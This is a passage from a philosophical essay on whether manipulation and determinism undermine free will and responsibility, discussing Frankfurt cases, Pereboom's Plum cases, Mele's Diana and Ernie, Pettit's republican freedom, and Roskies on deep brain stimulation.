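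The murderer in this story certainly acts, and for reasons, but she is a different character with the kind woman's body and memories. The psychologists replaced the kind woman rather than getting her to commit murder. Similarly, if a manipulator were ordered to make a woman who loves her house sell it, rewriting her values would evade the order as much as carry it out.

### A controller who never steps in

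In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a controller who has complete power over somebody and never uses it. *Agency and intervention* (Roskies, 2015) retells the case with a neuroscientist who monitors the brain of a man called Harry and will intervene only if Harry is about to make a decision the neuroscientist dislikes. If the neuroscientist intervenes, Harry isn't responsible for what he then does. But if Harry, for his own reasons, decides as the neuroscientist hoped, the neuroscientist doesn't intervene, and Harry seems fully responsible even though he could not have done anything else.

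Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative. If he is right, responsibility depends on what actually produced a decision, not on what would have happened otherwise.

The best-known objection concerns how the controller knows when to step in. Suppose the woman always blushes shortly before deciding to sell, and he will intervene if she doesn't blush. If the blush guarantees the decision, something has already determined it, and anyone who thinks a determined decision can't be a responsible one will deny that she is responsible. If the blush only makes the decision likely, she can still change her mind after blushing, so she has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have since designed more elaborate cases to avoid this problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

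### Professor Plum and Ms White

A universe is deterministic if its past and laws allow only one future. Compatibilists think people in such a universe could still be free and responsible, and incompatibilists think they could not. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, argues from four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White. The first case has a manipulator much like the reductionist's.

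1. A team of neuroscientists can control Plum's neurons remotely by optogenetics. Just before he begins to reason about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill White.
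3. Strict training by his family and community gave Plum the same tendency, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe who reasons selfishly and kills White.

In every case Plum wants to kill White, approves of wanting to, and could have responded to strong enough reasons against it. He therefore meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for free action. As Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

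1. Plum is not free or responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between any case and the next could explain why he would become responsible.
3. So he is not free or responsible in Case 4.

If Plum in Case 4 could be anybody in a deterministic universe, then nobody in that universe is free or responsible. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

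This explanation is open to doubt. De Marco and Cyr describe versions in which the manipulated agent has a small chance of falling unconscious instead of deciding. Nothing determines his decision any longer, but he hardly seems more responsible for it. He may therefore seem not to be responsible because of something about the manipulation itself, rather than because of determinism, as Pereboom claims.

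Mele's story of Diana and Ernie moves the manipulation back to before the agent's birth. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings it about, and creates that egg in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled adult, thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned. In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Paul Torek makes it the theft of a wallet. The argument is:

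1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie is not free or responsible when he steals the wallet.
2. There is no relevant difference between Ernie and somebody whom ordinary causes produced in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises. If both arguments succeed and the universe is deterministic, a manipulator who steered the woman's decision would not have taken away any freedom, because she never had any. If the arguments fail, what he did to her tells us little about people who aren't being manipulated.

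### Only the present counts

Frankfurt rejects the first premise. He thinks responsibility depends only on how an agent's desires, reasons and choices fit together when she acts. He accepts that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and holds that she would then be responsible for what she did with it. On his view, the new Sally is to blame for killing George, and Plum is to blame for killing White.

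Michael McKenna supports this view by reversing Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna also points out that some people, such as new parents and religious converts, change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, and we still hold them responsible. He adds that Sally may be to blame for fewer things than Chuck. She is responsible for the killing but not for her character, whereas Chuck deliberately trained himself out of his earlier doubts about torturing animals.

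Moore attacks the view by imagining the device first on the man's arm, where everyone agrees that he is innocent, and then moving it back through his nervous system one neuron at a time. At some point the stimulation produces selfish reasoning as well as a movement. Later, the scientist also stimulates whatever makes the man approve of his desire to kill. On Frankfurt's view, this last step might be what makes the man guilty, but Moore finds it hard to believe that further interference could do that.

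Maria Sekatskaya's series of cases leads to the opposite verdict. In the first case, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White. In the second, a neuroscientist disguised as the colleague tells him the same thing. In the next three, she makes him hallucinate the conversation, gives him a false memory of it, and finally produces the desire directly. Plum seems responsible in the first case, and no single change from one case to the next seems large enough to excuse him.

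Moore thinks the worst outcome for his argument is a stalemate. That seems about right, and it is a reason to distrust both series. Removing one hair at a time can turn a full head of hair into a bald one, but this doesn't prove that there is no difference between them.

### Where the values came from

Other compatibilists think that responsibility also depends on an agent's history. Chuck helped to form his own values, while the psychologists bypassed every ability Sally had to examine and revise hers. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation in which an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie just as the psychologists changed Sally. Natalie seems no more to blame than Sally, although nobody manipulated her. A historical account can explain this because the storm bypassed her abilities too, but an account that requires a manipulator can't. The historical account also applies to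 good deeds. If Chuck woke up with Sally's old values and gave his money to charity, many people would hesitate to give him the credit.

Historical accounts imply that even the full physical state of a brain would not settle whether its owner was to blame, which is an odd result for the reductionist. In principle, somebody could also overwrite Sally's memories and make her brain an exact duplicate of Chuck's. On these accounts, Chuck would be responsible for his next murder but the duplicate would not be responsible for hers, at least at first.

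Ernie is the difficult case for these accounts. Diana does all her work before he exists, and he has thirty years to develop and question his values. Many defenders of historical accounts therefore accept that he is responsible. Similarly, Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer considers Plum responsible in Case 2, but not in Case 1, where the process behind his decision is not properly his own.

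Fischer's position is somewhat plausible because we all begin life with tendencies we did not choose, and what we do with them later seems to matter. It also suggests that the woman's new values might have become her own if she still held them ten years later, after many chances to question them.

### The more stable cause

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a difference between manipulation and determinism that is meant to hold even in Diana's case. Tierney and Glick explain it in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* with two men who each find a wallet containing $500 in a deserted street and decide to keep the money. One of them, Danny, was conceived in the ordinary way. The other, Manny, has a life exactly like Danny's, except that Diana created him so that he would steal.

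Deery and Nahmias use a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. By this test, both men's decisions cause their thefts. But the connection between a cause and its effect can be stronger or weaker in two respects. Tierney and Glick call a cause reliable if, with the circumstances held fixed, the effect can be predicted under many different changes to the cause. They call it stable if the connection persists under many changes in the circumstances. Deery and Nahmias hold that the source of an action is the cause with the strongest overall connection to it, and that agents are fully free and responsible only if they are the source of their action.

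Suppose that any of ten things might happen in the street. In seven cases, such as rain, Danny and Manny would both steal the money. In the other three, such as the arrival of a police officer or an exciting phone call from a sister, a man who reasoned as they do would not. Manny's deliberation therefore leads to theft in seven cases out of ten. Diana's decision leads to it in all ten, because if a call had been coming, she would have designed a Manny who had switched off his phone. Her decision is a more stable cause of his theft than his deliberation is, but nobody like her caused Danny's theft.

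Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can identify different people as the source of an action. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because he can choose the day, the place and the weapon, while the boss chooses little more than whether to hire him. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the payment gives the assassin a reason to get round obstacles. If only the more stable cause counts as the source, the assassin is not fully responsible for the murder, and if only the more reliable one counts, the boss isn't. If either is enough, both men are sources, but then Manny might also be a source of his own theft. Tierney and Glick conclude that every way of resolving the conflict either gives the wrong verdict about responsibility or undermines the reply to the manipulation argument.

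The objection is serious for a general theory of responsibility. Torek adds that one person's responsibility doesn't normally reduce another's, since two people who commit a crime together can both be fully to blame. Deery and Nahmias do allow two agents to share responsibility when their holds on an action are equally strong, but this doesn't help with the case of the assassin.

Stability may still be a good measure of how much control a manipulator has, even if it is a poor measure of the other person's guilt. A manipulator who monitors the woman until she signs, and corrects her whenever she wavers, is a very stable cause of the sale. One who presses a button once and leaves is a much less stable cause, because her sister could still talk her out of it. By the same measure, the algorithm that guided living worms had little control over those that left its target for food.

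### Whose decision is it?

Buckareff thinks that Pereboom's Case 1 goes wrong at an earlier point, because Plum's decision is not an intentional action at all. He starts from Davidson's requirement that desires cause an action in the right way. In Davidson's example of the wrong way, a climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the movement he wanted, but he hasn't dropped the man intentionally.

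In a case from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intention from his brain, then produces the motor signals needed to carry it out herself. The movement matches the man's intention, but she decides whether it happens. Many philosophers conclude that the man has not acted.

According to Buckareff, Case 1 has a similar structure. Plum starts to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists detect this and determine how his mind is made up. For the decision to be his own, he would have to guide the process to its end as well as begin it. In Case 4 he does guide it, and it makes no difference whether the process is deterministic.

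If Buckareff is right, the manipulator can make the woman's brain produce an intention to sell, but by controlling her deliberation he prevents that intention from being her decision. This new difficulty is logical, so no instrument would let him make her decide in this way.

The argument does not apply to every intervention in a brain. Roskies imagines a neuroscientist who restores Harry's agency by detecting his decisions on one side of a damaged circuit and passing them to the other side, so that he can carry them out. Buckareff's test is whose goals guide the process, so he says much the same of a prosthesis that helps Plum make decisions but has no goals of its own.

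But goals may not be enough to separate the cases. Pereboom observes that news that the home team lost can make people more selfish for a while, and they remain responsible for what they do. Buckareff replies that nobody is using the news to guide them. Suppose, then, that somebody tells Plum the score in order to make him selfish, knowing that it will work. Plum becomes selfish because someone else wanted him to, but he surely still makes his own decision. Buckareff could answer that Plum is responding to a fact about the world, whereas the button gives him nothing to respond to. If that is right, the way Plum is influenced matters as well as the goal.

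The opposite problem arises if a machine that nobody designed happens to stimulate the same neurons. No other agent's goals are involved, so Buckareff seems committed to saying that Plum decides for himself, although everything in Plum's head is the same as before. Buckareff's conclusion is easier to accept for a manipulator who controls the deliberation step by step than for one who presses a button and leaves Plum to think. He doesn't extend the argument to Diana, who never interferes with Ernie's deliberation.

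### What Diana would have to know

Diana has to know thirty years in advance what Ernie will do. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody in a universe with our laws could know this, even if the universe were deterministic. They imagine a chain of dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and should light up a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. A solar flare leaves the sun just as the first domino falls, and its radiation disables the sign's switch when it arrives. No warning could have reached the Earth sooner, because nothing travels faster than light.

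Torek applies similar reasoning to Ernie. Tiny differences can grow into large ones over thirty years, so Diana would need to know the state of every particle within thirty light years to guarantee the theft. A goddess outside the universe might know all this. But a physical Diana would have to store the information close enough to Mary to act on it, and that smaller region has no room for a second copy of everything. She would also need to collect information faster than light could bring it.

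Torek also argues that ordinary determinism is less like manipulation than it seems. In the leading deterministic theories of physics, the exact state of the universe at any moment fixes the earlier states as well as the later ones. If Alice left for work a second later, a different snowflake might blow off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks afterwards. Nobody thinks this connection threatens her control over when she leaves. Torek thinks the microscopic past is no more of a threat, because it is tied to what we do now just as the future is. Diana is different if she stands outside physics, because nothing Ernie does affects her, and she would have brought about the theft some other way if his reasons had been different.

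An incompatibilist need not accept this. Alice can't choose the snowflake, and Ernie can't choose the arrangement of particles before his birth, whichever way the laws run. Torek agrees that people have no control over the microscopic past, and claims only that this past isn't an independent obstacle to what they do. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether freedom requires more than the absence of such obstacles.

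Torek then supposes that Diana is physical, under whatever new laws would make her possible, and argues that she couldn't be a separate agent who controls Ernie. Knowledge as we understand it depends on rough records that survive small disturbances, but Diana must keep every detail. If she only mirrors Ernie without knowing anything about him, she doesn't control him. If she does count as knowing and controlling him, her thoughts and his fix each other in every detail, more closely than two regions of one brain do. Ernie's thinking is then part of hers, so there is only one agent, and anyone who punished Ernie would be punishing Diana.

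The second half of this dilemma is less convincing. Two minds could have all the same information and still want different things. Ernie wants the wallet, for example, while Diana may care only about some later result of the theft. The case for a single agent is stronger when a manipulator with access to every neuron uses their own equipment to do the woman's thinking for her.

The limits on Diana's knowledge also do little to protect the woman from a manipulator who acts shortly before she decides. To guarantee what she will do in the next second, he would in theory have to know about everything within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. But hardly any of it is likely to matter, and he doesn't need a guarantee. If his method works 99 times out of 100, the one failure doesn't make her any freer the other 99 times.

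### Being manipulable

Even if somebody could steer the woman's decisions, it would not follow that they were never up to her. A reductionist might argue that it does, but this confuses the possibility of manipulation with actual manipulation, and most people will never meet such a manipulator.

Frankfurt's idle controller is the best argument that the mere possibility of manipulation makes no difference. Everything that goes into the woman's decision is the same whether or not he is waiting in the next room. Deery and Nahmias report that even Pereboom and Mele don't think predicting someone's decision without intervening threatens freedom, or at least not in the way that manipulation does. People have always been open to manipulation with drugs, flattery and lies, yet we don't excuse a sober driver just because somebody could have spiked his drink.

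Being manipulable also doesn't show that a person's decisions are determined. In a brain where chance plays a part, a manipulator can succeed by raising the chance of a decision from 10 to 90 percent. And if Torek is right about Diana, it might be impossible to fix even a fully deterministic person's actions decades ahead. So to conclude that a person isn't free because someone could steer her, the reductionist needs a separate argument that determinism, or physical causation in general, rules out freedom.

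The best case on the other side comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If somebody has instruments that can change the woman's mind at will, and nobody can stop him from using them, she is in a similar position. She keeps her house only as long as he allows it. If she knows about him, she may also start to avoid decisions he would dislike, so his power would affect what she does even if he never used it.

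Both arguments can be right, because one concerns responsibility and the other concerns freedom. The idle controller does not reduce the woman's responsibility for a decision she has made for her own reasons, but he does reduce her freedom in Pettit's sense, which depends on whether she is at someone's mercy. Pettit's argument requires a power that is more or less ready for someone to use. Nobody becomes her master just because brains might one day be controllable, or because a laboratory has her connectome but no means of acting on her brain. Once the laboratory acquires the instruments to do so, she has grounds for complaint even if it never uses them on her.

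### Agency in several dimensions

The arguments about Plum and Ernie mostly treat agents as either responsible or not. Roskies thinks this is too simple for real interventions in the brain. She suggests judging interventions by their effects on a person's capacities, and offers eight questions. Does the person form an intention, and does she form it in the normal way? Does she act for reasons? Has she formed her beliefs rationally, and does she endorse her desires? Can she assess her intentions, and can she hold back her responses? Does the action feel voluntary to her?

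Deep brain stimulation can improve some of these capacities and damage others. Roskies describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who could move well while his stimulator was on, but became manic and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted it, his judgement returned, but he was too disabled to leave his bed. He had to choose between being lucid but bedridden in a nursing home and being mobile but manic in a psychiatric ward, and while lucid he chose the ward. A single scale of agency could not show whether the treatment had increased or reduced his agency, so Roskies proposes measuring several dimensions separately and giving most weight to the ones the patient values.

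Stimulation can also change what people want and believe. A man known as Mr B, who was receiving it for obsessive compulsive disorder, had always had wide musical tastes. With the current on, he wanted to listen only to Johnny Cash, and this preference disappeared when the stimulators stopped. When doctors raised the current for a man with Tourette's syndrome, he crouched in a corner, spoke like a child and feared that they would throw him into the basement. The doctors were not trying to produce any of these effects, so these cases are not evidence that anybody can choose how a person's tastes or beliefs will change.

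Roskies found nothing in such reports that our everyday ideas about agency couldn't describe. She admits this may be partly because doctors use those ideas when deciding what to report. She also rejects the argument that agency must be an illusion because stimulation shows that behaviour is physical. Her objection is that this argument assumes nothing physical could be an agent.

The answers to her questions are clear when the manipulator moves the woman's hand, because the woman forms no intention to sign. When he tilts her deliberation, most of the answers are favourable, but it is doubtful whether she forms her intention in the normal way. Sally does well on nearly all the questions even after the psychologists have changed her character. She reflects, acts for reasons, endorses her desire and carries out a plan. The questions test how well an agent works now, so they miss a change of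 character for the same reason Frankfurt's account does. To detect it, a doctor would also have to ask how the patient came by her values and compare her with how she was before.
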